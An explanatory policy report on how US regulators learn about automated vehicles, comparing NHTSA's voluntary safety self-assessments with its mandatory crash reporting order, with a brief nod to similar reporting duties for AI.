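# Voluntary and mandatory disclosure of capabilities and incidents: automated vehicles and AI systems

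## What a regulator needs to know about an automated system

Automated vehicles are road vehicles in which software does some or all of the driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, gets much of its information about them from the companies that build and run them. Since 2017 it has invited developers to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment, which describes their approach to safety. Since 2021 it has also ordered named companies to report certain crashes. Regulators of artificial intelligence also depend on developers for information, and governments have begun to write reporting duties for AI that resemble the older ones for vehicles, which already have a record to examine.

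### Who is driving

Engineers and regulators sort these vehicles on a six-level scale from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers. A Level 0 car has no sustained automation, though it may sound warnings or brake in an emergency. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current crash reporting order, gives short legal definitions of the other levels. A Level 1 system helps with steering or speed, but not both at once. A Level 2 system controls both together while the human stays fully engaged. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, but the human must be ready to take over when it signals. Within its limits, a Level 4 system doesn't need a human ready to take over, and the people on board are passengers. A Level 5 system would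 drive anywhere.

Vehicles at most levels of this scale are already on the road. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), carmakers have sold Level 2 systems since the mid-2010s and a few Level 3 systems since 2021. Level 4 vehicles operate mostly as taxis, in cities such as Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, and nobody sells a Level 5 vehicle.

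The step from Level 2 to Level 3 is one notch among several, but it is where the driver changes. When a car on Level 2 driver assistance hits someone, a human was driving, with help. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not write vehicle rules, reported on two fatal crashes of this sort. As the law firm Covington (2026) recounts, the Board blamed drivers who had relied too heavily on the automation. It also recommended that NHTSA write safety regulations for Level 2 systems, so it did not treat the drivers' fault as the end of the matter. With a Level 3 system in control, the human must answer a request to take over but has no duty to keep watching for whatever the system misses. A crash in that state is first of all a question about the product. (The levels are engineering descriptions and do not settle liability; a court may well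 divide the blame differently.)

A system at Level 3, 4 or 5 is an automated driving system (ADS), which means it performs the whole driving task under at least some conditions. Under the crash reporting order, a prototype counts as an ADS if its developer intends it to become one, even with a safety operator on board. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where NHTSA publishes the crash data, notes that companies have sometimes reported an ADS as Level 2, or the reverse.

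An ADS's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its developer has designed it to work, including roads, speeds and weather. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) describes an ADS as keeping control of the vehicle within the situations its designers had in mind. Without the ODD, the level is a poor guide to what a vehicle can do, because a shuttle that circles a retirement village at 15 miles per hour and a truck that crosses a mountain pass at night can both be Level 4.

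### Certification first, investigation afterwards

In many countries, a government body must approve a type of vehicle or equipment before anyone may sell it. James Owens, then NHTSA's deputy head, explained in *NHTSA and the Future of Automotive Technology* around the start of 2021 that the United States has no such step. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the manufacturer itself certifies that a vehicle meets the applicable federal safety standards and shows this on a permanent label. It may not certify the vehicle if, taking reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect.

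NHTSA's vehicle safety standards cover equipment such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags, but none of them tests whether software drives well. In June 2026 the agency proposed to drop the requirement for a hand or foot brake control in vehicles that no human will drive. These vehicles would still have to stop within the set distance. Covington quotes the agency as saying that whether a vehicle brakes at the right moment is "an independent question".

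Owens argued for leaving that question open because a federal standard must by law use objective, repeatable tests, and NHTSA cannot write those for designs that are still changing. He also cited early airbags, which the agency mandated without important information and which killed or badly injured people, particularly women, who sat too close to the steering wheel. His argument is weaker now that driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities. But NHTSA (2026) told Congress in March that it was continuing to research how to test and assess the driving performance of an ADS, so the lack of a test is partly due to the lack of a method.

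Changes under discussion in 2026 would not add an approval step either. In June a United Nations body approved a global regulation for these systems with American support, but NHTSA would have to write its own rule before any of it applied to manufacturers in the United States. A bill before Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and provide it on request. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the bill would keep self-certification and require no approval in advance.

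Owens wrote that every vehicle and piece of equipment must be free of unreasonable risk to safety, whether or not a standard covers it. NHTSA's 2016 *Enforcement Guidance Bulletin* applied this general duty to automation, stating that a vulnerability in automated safety technology is a safety defect if it poses such a risk.

NHTSA enforces the duty after the fact. It gathers information and, if it sees cause, opens an investigation, which generally takes 4 to 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, the government first makes an initial decision that a defect exists, gives the manufacturer the information behind it, and hears the manufacturer's response. If the final decision goes against the manufacturer, the government orders it to notify owners and fix the defect. A manufacturer must also report a defect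 without being asked once it learns of the defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety. The repair is free to the owner. For an automated vehicle, it can be an over-the-air software update, as the 2025 edition of the Congressional Research Service report describes.

NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale, so it cannot demand test results as a condition of approval and has to learn how automated vehicles drive largely from those already in traffic. It hears of problems from manufacturers, owners, dealers, the police and online reports. The crash reporting order adds a steadier source of information. IIHS (2026), the research institute that American car insurers fund, calls it the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. Early notice matters more than with human drivers because a software fault is usually present in every car in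 a fleet that runs the same version, while one person's bad habit is limited to the car that person drives.

### Claims, incidents and exposure

A hypothetical company runs 200 Level 4 taxis in one city and covers 10 million miles in a year. Before opening, it publishes a description of its system, stating that the taxis keep to mapped streets with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, stay off the road in snow, use two kinds of sensor to detect pedestrians, and pull over if either kind fails. From these claims about design and capability, a regulator can see which hazards the company considered and, with some experience, which it overlooked. The regulator can also compare later events with the claims. If a taxi slides into a parked van during a snowstorm, the first question is why it was on the road. But even if the company makes every claim sincerely, its taxis could still fail to detect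 people in dark clothing.

Over the year the company records 24 crashes. In nine of them, a taxi clipped something that stuck partway into its lane, such as an open truck door. A pattern like this in an incident record can start a defect investigation, and a regulator can spot it without a mileage figure. (In May 2026, NHTSA opened a real investigation into the developer Avride over crashes that involved partly blocked lanes, among other things.) A record of crashes alone leaves out near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, so it would not show that a cyclist had swerved in time on forty other evenings.

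A regulator cannot tell whether a fleet is safe from its crash count alone. It also needs to know the fleet's exposure, which is the amount of use, such as miles driven, in which an incident could have occurred. Suppose one company had 24 crashes in 10 million miles and a rival had 6 in 1 million miles. The first company had four times as many crashes, but its rate was much lower, at 2.4 crashes per million miles against the rival's 6.

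A single total for miles can also mislead. Suppose 12 of the company's 24 crashes happened in 1 million miles of driving in rain, and the other 12 in 9 million dry miles. Its rate is then 12 crashes per million miles in the wet and about 1.3 in the dry. If it expands to a city where half its miles will be wet, and nothing else changes, it should expect the average of those two rates, about 6.7 crashes per million miles. That is nearly three times the overall rate of 2.4 it could truthfully have advertised. Exposure data is most useful when the company breaks it down by the conditions that define the ODD.

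Death rates are harder to compare because deaths are so rare. Owens gave the American rate for 2019 as 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers covering 10 million miles a year would average 0.11 deaths a year, and about nine years in ten would pass without one. A year without a death is therefore very weak evidence that the taxis are safer than people. On the usual statistical assumptions, the company would need about 270 million miles without a death, or 27 years at its present size, to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was below the human one. The Congressional Research Service notes that such proof may take a very high mileage and that frequent updates undermine it, since the new software may not perform like the old. This is a good reason to collect data on minor crashes too, since they happen often enough to measure.

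NHTSA's crash reporting order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. When NHTSA first released the crash data, it warned that nobody could use them to compare one manufacturer's safety with another's. The crash form does connect incidents with design claims in one field, which records whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed to operate in. However, that field is one of three that a company may ask NHTSA to treat as confidential business information and withhold from the public.

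### Four questions about a disclosure

What a regulator learns also depends on whether disclosure is compulsory and whether it concerns the design of a system or events in its use. If disclosure is optional, the regulator receives information only from companies that choose to provide it, and it can infer little from the fact that a company has reported nothing.

The form of a disclosure also affects what a regulator learns. Free prose lets the writer choose what to cover, which makes it easier to explain an unfamiliar failure but also easier to avoid discussing one. Fixed fields let analysts count and compare reports, and show when an answer is missing. The recipient matters too. Rivals, researchers and journalists can check a public statement, but a company may tell a regulator in confidence what it would never publish.

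The answers can combine in almost any way. The safety case in the SELF DRIVE bill would be compulsory, yet it would concern design, take the form of an argument, and go to the regulator on request. A company could equally volunteer its crash records in a standard table. NHTSA's two instruments happen to sit far apart:

| | Self-assessment | Crash report |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | No | Yes, for named companies |
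| Design or events? | Design, testing and approach to safety | Individual crashes |
| Prose or fields? | Free prose on suggested topics | Fixed form with a narrative |
| Who receives it? | The public | NHTSA, which publishes most of it |

The voluntary self-assessment and the mandatory crash reporting order differ in subject, form and, partly, audience. The guidance behind the self-assessment, which NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems* summarises, focuses on vehicles at automation Levels 3 to 5, while the order also covers Level 2.

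If NHTSA has learned more about failures from mandatory crash reports than from voluntary self-assessments, the reason may be that the reports are compulsory, or simply that they ask about crashes. Requiring companies to publish self-assessments might only have produced longer promotional documents. A voluntary scheme with a good crash form might have collected much of what the crash-reporting order collects, or only the part that flatters companies. Isolating the effect of compulsion would require comparing mandatory and voluntary crash reports filed on the same form.

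The closest comparison between voluntary and mandatory reporting is NHTSA's experience before and after it ordered companies to report crashes in 2021. NHTSA says its sources of timely crash notices before then were limited and generally inconsistent across manufacturers. This is some evidence that mandatory reporting works better, but the order also introduced a common form and fixed deadlines, which could explain some of any improvement.

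## The voluntary safety self-assessment

### From a signed letter to a public document

NHTSA first proposed a stricter version of the self-assessment in the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of September 2016. It planned to ask each developer for a letter covering 15 areas of safety, addressed to the agency's chief counsel. For each area, a company official would tick one of three boxes (meets the guidance, does not meet it, or not applicable) and add a name, title, signature and date. NHTSA expected the letter at least four months before a new automated feature began testing on public roads. It also expected a new letter after any significant update, such as software that let the vehicle drive faster or in worse weather.

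The letter was voluntary too, but NHTSA wrote that the agency might later make it compulsory. NHTSA also wanted developers to collect data on near misses in which the system detected a danger and avoided it. None of this could take effect until NHTSA completed a review under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the law that governs federal requests for information. Within a year, NHTSA's parent department had replaced the whole policy.

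The replacement, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2017), introduced the Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment. The new framework was "less burdensome", as NHTSA said. It reduced the previous 15 areas to 12 elements, removing privacy, ethics, and registration and certification, and it no longer covered Level 2 systems. The intended reader was now the public, particularly states and consumers, instead of the agency's lawyers.

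The boxes also changed, so that for each element a company could acknowledge either that it had considered the element during development or that the element did not apply. There was no longer a box for admitting a shortfall. A company that had considered how its vehicle should stop after a fault, but had got the answer badly wrong, could truthfully choose the first option. The Department created no way to make companies publish their assessments and did not ask them to delay testing until they had. It also strongly encouraged states not to turn the guidance into law.

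### The twelve elements

The table lists the elements and the working hours that NHTSA estimates are needed to write about each one. The estimates come from its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2025), which it filed to renew the scheme.

| Element | What developers should address | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | A design process that looks for hazards and plans for malfunctions | 30 |
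| Operational design domain (ODD) | The roads, places, speeds, weather and light that the system can handle | 25 |
| Object and event detection and response | How the system notices other road users and hazards, and reacts | 45 |
| Fallback | How the vehicle reaches a safe state when something fails | 90 |
| Validation methods | Tests in simulation, on tracks and on public roads | 90 |
| Human machine interface | How the vehicle and the people in and around it exchange information | 25 |
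| Vehicle cybersecurity | Protection against attacks, and plans for responding to them | 25 |
| Crashworthiness | Protection of people when a crash happens | 25 |
| Post-crash behaviour | Making the vehicle safe afterwards, for example by cutting its power | 25 |
| Data recording | Keeping the data that would explain a crash | 90 |
| Consumer education and training | Teaching staff, dealers and users what the system can and cannot do | 45 |
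| Federal, state and local laws | Obeying traffic law, and adapting when it changes | 85 |

The topics are sensible, but none has a unit of measurement or a pass mark. Under fallback, for instance, a company doesn't have to give a stopping distance or say how often the manoeuvre works in tests. The Department said this was because the technology was changing quickly and "no single standard exists" for judging a developer's methods. Under data recording, it encouraged companies to collect data on crashes that injure someone or leave a vehicle needing a tow, but it did not ask them to publish the number of those crashes or the miles driven.

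NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* shows that the agency expected little detail. It works through crashworthiness for a fictitious four-seat Level 4 vehicle, and its entries are mostly requests for summaries of crash simulations, benchmarks, and measures to protect children. A company could complete the template without reporting any crash test results.

NHTSA expects a "high-level summary" and describes the self-assessment as a chance for companies to "showcase their approach to safety" without giving away proprietary information. The stated aims are to show the public that developers are thinking about safety and talking to the government, to encourage the industry to set its own norms, and to build trust. A free-form document suits those aims well enough, but it is a mistake to treat it as evidence that a vehicle is safe, because nobody in the federal government has checked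 it. NHTSA neither reviews nor approves the documents. It budgets four hours of one analyst's time a year, or $256.24, to read and post them, assuming that four appear and each takes about an hour.

### What companies wrote

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, published the first self-assessment. Waymo (2017) reported more than 3.5 million test miles on real roads. The September 2020 edition, Waymo (2020), reported more than 20 million, along with 15 billion miles in simulation, and described sensors that could respond to objects up to 300 metres away. These figures show how far the vehicles had driven and what their sensors could do, not how often they crashed. Waymo also named some of its methods for finding hazards, such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, but its account of those methods does not list the hazards found.

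Some of Waymo's claims are specific enough to check. For example, it wrote that every vehicle has backup steering and brakes, and a second computer that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop if the main one fails. A passenger could not confirm this, but an inspector with access to a vehicle could do so within hours.

The most informative passage in the 2020 edition is about a product that Waymo abandoned. In 2012, Waymo tested a Level 3 system for freeways and found that the people behind the wheel trusted it too much and did not watch the road closely enough to take over safely. This negative result would be useful to a regulator considering Level 3, but it also helps Waymo promote the fully driverless system it went on to build.

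A page of background statistics in the same edition lists 12 billion Americans over 40 with impaired vision and "36,560 thousand" deaths on American roads in 2018. Both figures are a thousand times too large. The errors have nothing to do with how the vehicles drive, but a reviewer assigned to check the document would probably have caught them.

BMW's self-assessment covered a Level 3 system, for which the time a driver has to take back control is crucial. The Eno Center for Transportation's *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress*, published during the Covid-19 pandemic, describes the document as one of the most thorough up to then. Its longest section dealt with the interface between car and driver, yet BMW gave the handover period only as "several seconds". At 60 miles per hour, a car covers 264 feet in three seconds and 880 feet in ten. Other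 developers had not specified a handover procedure either, and BMW acknowledged that it still had studies to run, so the vagueness may reflect unfinished research more than concealment. BMW defined the ODD more precisely, limiting it to limited-access highways in weather that did not impair the sensors. A tester could check the road restriction by trying to switch the system on in a side street.

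Uber published *A Principled Approach to Safety* in 2018 and later sold the division that wrote it. *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) quotes Uber's assurance that test drivers knew the limits of the ODD and were prepared to take control outside them. Training records could confirm that drivers knew the limits, but their readiness to take control is much harder to establish. Waymo's experience in 2012 is a reason to doubt that a person who is prepared on paper is watching the road at the right moment. AutoX, whose link NHTSA has since removed as inactive, wrote in 2018 that remote staff could check and overrule the software's decisions. The quoted sentence does not give the delay involved or how often staff stepped in. GM wrote the same year that its software marks any area it cannot see as unknown and drives accordingly,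 a claim that is easier to test because a parked truck and a dummy pedestrian would be enough.

The self-assessments are hard to rank even on a single element. *Perspective on Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments* (Williams, 2019), a presentation by an NHTSA official, includes four unnamed companies' accounts of fallback. In the most precise one, the vehicle turns on its hazard lights, sounds the horn, holds the steering where it was and slows at a constant rate until it stops. Anyone could film the vehicle and check whether it does this, but the company left out the rate, and a reader might also wonder what happens where the road bends. The other three accounts describe systems that choose a suitable response, such as slowing down, pulling over or stopping. None of the four gives a speed, a distance or a failure rate.

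The study by Martinho and colleagues covers more companies but had a different aim. The researchers started from the 66 companies that held permits to test automated vehicles in California in June 2020, and collected 86 business and technical reports from 29 of them, all from the previous five years and available as PDF files. They looked for 21 ethical issues in these documents, first by reading and then by searching for keywords. More companies addressed safety and cybersecurity than any other issue, and none addressed fairness or hidden costs. The researchers found the tone "overwhelmingly positive", and pointed out that the companies were writing for investors, consumers and regulators. They also found many admissions that crashes would still happen. For example, Nuro, which makes delivery vehicles, wrote that it might be involved in a collision at some point.

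These results support the complaint about tone more than the complaint about missing evidence. The sample mixes self-assessments with white papers and sustainability reports, and a company counts as addressing safety whether it offers a slogan or a test result. Counting the checkable figures in each self-assessment would better show what a regulator can learn from it.

The self-assessments also go out of date. NHTSA wrote in 2025 that it knew of no company that had updated its full self-assessment, and of only two that had added an appendix. But the agency, which maintains the index, had missed several updates, and at least two companies kept their self-assessments current for a time. Besides Waymo's two editions, VentureBeat's *Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 18 accidents over 20 months* mentions a new Waymo report every year from 2017. Automotive Fleet's *Ford Updates Safety Self-Assessment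 for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2021) describes a revision of Ford's 2018 document that covered new launch cities and expanded testing. Under the 2016 plan, companies would have sent the agency's chief counsel a letter about each significant update.

### Who published, and who did not

In its first estimate, NHTSA counted 45 companies with permission to test in California in November 2017 and expected the number to reach 60. Months after the guidance came out, only Waymo had published a self-assessment. Consumer Watchdog's *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* described it as "more like a marketing brochure" but gave Waymo credit for doing something. Ford and GM published next, and a comparison in Traffic Technology Today found the three very similar, with each company testing a Level 4 vehicle inside a mapped area of a city. Williams listed 16 self-assessments published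 by June 2019.

Growth was slow after that. In October 2024, NHTSA compiled a list of 59 developers from its own index, California's list of permit holders, and the companies that had filed crash reports, leaving out those no longer operating in the United States. It counted 27 of the 59, or 46 percent, as having published a self-assessment. That count is generous because it includes two developers that had only a web page and four whose links no longer worked.

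In August 2026, the index on NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page had 26 entries, plus nine names whose links the agency had removed as inactive. Of the 16 documents that Williams listed in 2019, ten were still there. Five had moved to the inactive list (AutoX, Robomart, Starsky Robotics, TuSimple and Uber), and a joint document from Mercedes-Benz and Bosch was on neither list. The missing links make it harder to compare a failed company's claims with what became of its vehicles. BMW, Tesla and Avride, the developer whose crashes NHTSA began investigating in 2026, were also on neither list. The guidance does not cover the Level 2 systems in the cars that Tesla sells, but it would cover the company's robotaxis.

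In 2025 NHTSA cut its forecast from 20 new self-assessments a year to four. It estimated that each one takes 600 hours and costs $70,596 in labour, so the cut lowered the industry's expected work from 12,000 hours a year to 2,400.

The forecast relies on a table of publication dates that cannot be right. The table lists one document from 2018 and one from 2019, although 16 existed by the middle of 2019. Perhaps NHTSA recorded the date of whichever edition it found online, in which case the table is evidence of updates it did not know about. The general finding of slow uptake still holds, because it depends on the totals and not on the dates.

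### Should silence have looked bad?

Economists have argued that a voluntary scheme should do better than this. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Sellers with good news have a reason to reveal it, so buyers become suspicious of sellers who say nothing, and that suspicion pushes the seller with the next-best news to disclose it too. This process is called unravelling.

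Suppose three taxi companies have crash rates of 2, 5 and 8 per million miles. Passengers know the three rates, but not which company has which. If no company publishes its rate, passengers assume the average, 5, for each. The company with a rate of 2 therefore gains by publishing. The two silent companies now average 6.5, so the one with a rate of 5 looks worse than it is, and it publishes too. Everyone can then work out that the last company's rate is 8. A regulator would learn all three rates without ordering anyone to report.

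However, this result can fail if publishing harms a company. Suppose the harm is equivalent to appearing to have 2 more crashes per million miles. The best company still publishes, because doing so lowers its apparent crash rate by 3. The middle company would lower its apparent rate by only 1.5, so it doesn't publish, and passengers can no longer tell it from the worst.

In the self-assessments, the chain breaks even earlier because the companies publish nothing that would let passengers rank them by safety. All three taxi companies could write that they had considered all 12 elements, and the least safe could produce the most polished document. Even if every developer in the country published on these terms, passengers would still have to guess which was safest.

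Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that a seller may keep quiet but cannot lie. Nobody checks the self-assessments before they go online, although a company that published an outright falsehood would be taking a legal risk. A vague statement is safer for the company. BMW's "several seconds" is true of many handover times, and a suspicious reader would have to assume the shortest one the phrase allows, but few customers read that way.

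The cost of writing an assessment probably explains little, since about $70,000 is a small sum for a company that runs a fleet of taxis, though it may matter to a start-up. The larger risk is probably that rivals and opposing lawyers could use a precise statement against the company. NHTSA knew early on that companies had difficulties with public disclosure, and held a public meeting in October 2017 specifically to hear about them.

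For silence to look bad, people must also notice it and believe that the company has something to disclose. NHTSA's own staff had to merge three lists to work out who could have published, and passengers are unlikely to do that before hailing a taxi. A new developer may have driven too few miles to know its own crash rate, so its silence could be innocent. Silence was also normal, since 32 of 59 developers had published nothing after seven years. NHTSA did not penalize silence, but it did offer a small reward for publishing. Its *U.S. Department of Transportation Recognizes Companies for Publicly Releasing AV Safety Self-Assessments* praised the companies for their "commitment to prioritizing safety".

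The low uptake therefore doesn't refute Grossman and Milgrom, because the scheme fell far short of meeting their conditions. The crash rates that some companies now publish voluntarily would be a fairer test.

### The case for keeping it

According to the Eno Center for Transportation, later self-assessments generally contained more information and supporting material than earlier ones. This is roughly what the Department hoped for when it left the format open, since a company could see what its rivals had covered and go further. The open format also let small companies take part with whatever material they already had.

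Some readers can also act on what they find. NHTSA wrote in its 2025 supporting statement that states requiring permits review a developer's self-assessment before issuing one. It was more cautious in its official notice from the same month, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), writing that some states "may consider" the information. Neither document includes a count of states or an example of a permit that depended on a self-assessment. Still, a state official deciding on a permit is much closer than a passenger to the suspicious buyer in the economists' argument, because the official can ask why a document is missing, or what "several seconds" means, and can delay the permit until the company answers. States also use the documents when they brief police and emergency crews, and NHTSA uses them as a starting point for research meetings with developers, where it can ask about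 the evidence behind them.

Critics wanted the scheme to continue, with changes. Consumers Union argued in Consumer Reports' *CU comments to NHTSA on the 2017 guidance for automated driving systems* that NHTSA should require self-assessments. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended the same, and also asked NHTSA to evaluate the assessments continually and decide whether they were adequate. Evaluation would probably change more than the requirement to submit, because companies would know that NHTSA could send their assessments back.

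IIHS, the insurers' research institute, proposed a smaller change when NHTSA sought comments on renewing the scheme. It wanted each company to describe how and where it would publish its crash and exposure data, so that outsiders could check its safety claims against what happened on the road. NHTSA replied that revising the 2017 guidance was outside the scope of the renewal and left the contents of the self-assessment unchanged. The approval shown on the index runs until April 30, 2028.

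## The mandatory crash reporting order

NHTSA could learn very little about crashes from the self-assessments, and in June 2021 it began requiring companies to report them. Under the crash reporting order, formally Standing General Order 2021-01, companies must report serious crashes within days and face heavy fines if they don't. NHTSA has amended the order three times, most recently in April 2025.

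### What the early-warning reports missed

Carmakers were already required to send NHTSA reports on some deaths and injuries. These early-warning reports come from an older regulation not written with automation in mind, and NHTSA explained in a 2026 filing why they fell short. A manufacturer has to report a death only after someone makes a claim or alleges a defect, and it files only once a quarter. Its report does not identify vehicles with an ADS or Level 2 driver assistance. Manufacturers that build few vehicles don't have to report injuries, and the regulation usually doesn't cover companies that run robotaxis but don't make them.

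Suppose that on January 10 a car using Level 2 driver assistance hits a parked truck, and the car's injured driver sends the carmaker a claim in April. The carmaker includes the claim in its second-quarter report, which it files after the end of June. NHTSA sees one injury among many, with nothing to show that software was steering. By that time the carmaker may have updated the software more than once, and an investigator would probably be too late to examine the car. If the driver never makes a claim, the crash does not appear in the early-warning reports.

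### The power to order reports

Section 30166(g) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets NHTSA require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". NHTSA used that power to issue *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). Because Congress had already granted the power, the agency did not have to propose a rule and wait for public comments first.

The Paperwork Reduction Act had held up the stricter self-assessment letter of 2016, but it was less of an obstacle this time. Under the Act, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must approve a request for information before an agency sends it out. NHTSA's *Emergency Clearance Request* (2021), dated June 28, asked OMB to skip the usual procedure. According to NHTSA (2021), OMB gave a six-month approval on June 30, one day after the agency issued the order.

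The order binds only the companies on its service list. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) reports 108 initial recipients, including carmakers and companies in robotics, electronics, ride-hailing and software. The original list included Apple, Verizon and LAVTA, a bus agency in Livermore, California. By May 2026, the list had 106 recipients. Drivers and independent dealers have no duties under the order, and a start-up has none until NHTSA serves it with a copy.

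The service lists also show that people have moved between the agency and the industry. Peter Simshauser received the 2021 order as general counsel of Motional, a robotaxi developer, and signed the 2025 version as NHTSA's chief counsel. James Owens, NHTSA's former deputy head, is listed as Nuro's recipient for the 2025 order.

### What counts as a crash, and when a company has notice

The order defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. A company's vehicle can be involved without touching anything. If a robotaxi brakes hard and the van behind it swerves into a lamp post, the robotaxi is involved if its braking contributed or someone alleges that it did. If the van swerves but hits nothing, there is no crash to report. In May 2026, NHTSA defended the definition as broad and objective,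 which leaves companies fewer subjective decisions about what qualifies.

The deadlines run from the day a company has notice of the crash. Notice means information in any form from any source inside or outside the company, including vehicle data, news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits. Under the current order, NHTSA treats a company as having notice once the company has received facts or allegations that fit the criteria, "regardless of whether the manufacturer has verified those facts".

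Suppose a cyclist posts online that a robotaxi knocked her down, but the company's sensor logs show no contact. The company must still report the alleged crash within five days of learning of the post, though it can give its own account in the narrative. If only confirmed crashes counted, the company could spend a month deciding whether it believed her. NHTSA would then receive reports of the crashes that companies accepted and miss the disputed ones, which may be those most worth investigating. The agency also wants reports while the evidence is fresh, and in 2026 it rejected proposals for a verification step partly because it would delay them.

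Some reports describe crashes that did not happen, or did not happen as alleged. A company must update its report if it receives important new information about a serious crash, but NHTSA does not require it to look for more. A company can report only what it knows. Robotaxi operators monitor their fleets closely, but the maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may never learn that the driver-assistance system was on during a crash.

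A crash must be reported only if the automation was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and when it ended. A car travelling at 60 miles per hour covers half a mile in 30 seconds, so the window includes crashes in which a human had already taken over. NHTSA chose this margin to allow for the handover and for drivers' confusion about who is in control. Without a margin, a company would not have to report a crash if its system had switched off one second before the impact. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) added that an attempt to switch the system on counts as engagement even if the system rejects it.

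### Deadlines, updates and fines

Under the April 2025 version, a company has five calendar days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital for treatment, if an air bag deployed, or if any vehicle struck a vulnerable road user. A vulnerable road user is anyone who is not in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. These criteria apply to both ADS and Level 2 vehicles, and the injured person or the air bag can be in the other car. A company must also report an ADS crash within five days if a vehicle needed towing.

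A company must report a less serious ADS crash by the 15th of the month after it receives notice of the crash, if it expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. It must also report crashes with less damage if the ADS vehicle was the only one involved, or if it struck another vehicle or an object. Level 2 systems have no monthly reporting requirement. NHTSA is stricter with an ADS because the software performs the whole driving task.

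If a company receives materially new information for any of nine fields after filing a five-day report, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month. The fields include whether the system was engaged, the worst injury alleged and the narrative. The earlier versions of the order also required updates to monthly reports, but the 2025 version does not.

A company that fails to respond fully, truthfully and on time risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. If each missing report were one violation, a company that hid 100 crashes would reach the cap in 50 days. NHTSA can also refer the matter to the Department of Justice, which can sue to compel a response.

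### Four versions

NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) moved filing from an uploaded PDF to a web form but did not change the reporting criteria. The 2023 and 2025 amendments changed what companies must report and when.

| Version | In force from | Death, hospital treatment or vulnerable road user | Air bag or tow-away only | Other ADS crashes | Month with nothing to report | Maximum penalty (per day; series) |
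|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | June 29, 2021 | 1 day, then an update on day 10 | 1 day, then an update on day 10 | All, monthly | Company must confirm | $22,992; $114,954,525 |
| August 2021 | August 12, 2021 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| April 2023 | May 15, 2023 | 1 day, then an update on day 10 | 5 days | All, monthly | Company must confirm | $26,315; $131,564,183 |
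| April 2025 | June 16, 2025 | 5 days; road user must have been struck | 5 days; tow-away counts for ADS only | Monthly, with a $1,000 threshold for some | No filing | $27,874; $139,356,994 |

FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) presents the latest changes as part of Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy's plan to build a federal framework for automated vehicles. NHTSA said it dropped the one-day deadline because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet it, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after a particularly noteworthy crash, so very little seems to have been lost by dropping the deadline.

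The rule on duplicate reports also changed. The 2023 order required a vehicle's manufacturer, the developer of its software and its operator each to report the same crash. Now one report is enough unless another company has materially different information. NHTSA found that duplicates had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion.

The change for vulnerable road users removed more information. Until 2025, a crash had to be reported within one day if a pedestrian or cyclist had allegedly influenced it, even without being hit. This covered, for example, a robotaxi that braked for a child at the kerb and was lightly hit by the car behind. Such a crash now goes into a monthly report if the damage is high enough, and otherwise isn't reported.

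In June 2025, NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to confirm each month that they had nothing to report. Under the earlier versions of the order, a company that filed nothing for a month was in violation, and one that falsely confirmed it had nothing to report was making an untrue statement to the government. Now a month without a report can mean that a company had no reportable crashes or that it failed to report them. NHTSA needs another source to tell which, and it does check police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported.

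### Two crashes under the four versions

A car using Level 2 driver assistance might drift into a guard rail on a bend and need to be towed, with no injuries or air bag deployment, and the driver might call the carmaker that afternoon. Under both 2021 versions of the order, the carmaker had to report such a crash within one day and file an update on the tenth day. The 2023 version allowed five days and required an update only if the carmaker learned something new. Since June 2025 the carmaker has not had to report it, because a tow-away no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable. Even if twenty such cars left the road at the same bend, NHTSA would have to learn of it from owners, the police or the press, unless the carmaker concluded that there was a defect.

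In the second crash, an empty robotaxi is stopped at a red light when another car rolls into the back of it at 3 miles per hour and scuffs the bumper. Under the first three versions of the order, the operator had to include this crash in its monthly reports. Since June 2025, the operator has had to report it only if it expects the damage to exceed $1,000, because the robotaxi was not the only vehicle involved and did not strike anything.

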